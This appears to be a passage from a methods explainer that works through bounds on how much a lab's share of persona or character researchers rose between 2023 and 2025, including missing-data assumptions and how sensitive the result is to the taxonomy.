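| Series breaks | The lab moved a product-behaviour team into its safety division in January 2025. The analyst classified its members by their work in both years. |
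| Range | A rise of 6 to 11 points, if the people with unknown topics were between half and twice as likely as the others to work on character. |
| Rival causes | The launch of a consumer chatbot in 2024, the discovery of emergent misalignment in 2025, and a change in how researchers thought about models. The data don't separate them. |
| Result against the claim | A range entirely below five points. A range that included five would leave the claim undecided. |

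Three of the 50 people with known topics in 2023 were persona researchers (6%), as were 14 of the 100 in 2025 (14%). Under the stated assumption, between 3% and 12% of the ten unknown people in 2023 were also persona researchers, which puts the lab's overall share between 5.5% and 7%. The same calculation for 2025 gives 12.8% to 16.3%. The range for the rise is therefore 5.8 points (12.8 − 7) to 10.8 points (16.3 − 5.5).

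Without the assumption, all the unknown people could have worked on character in one year and none in the other, so the change could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 23. Readers who doubt the assumption need to see this wider range too.

The analyst should also report how much the result depends on the taxonomy. Three of the 14 people in 2025 studied emergent misalignment. If the definition had excluded them, the range would have been 3 to 7 points, and the claim would have been undecided.
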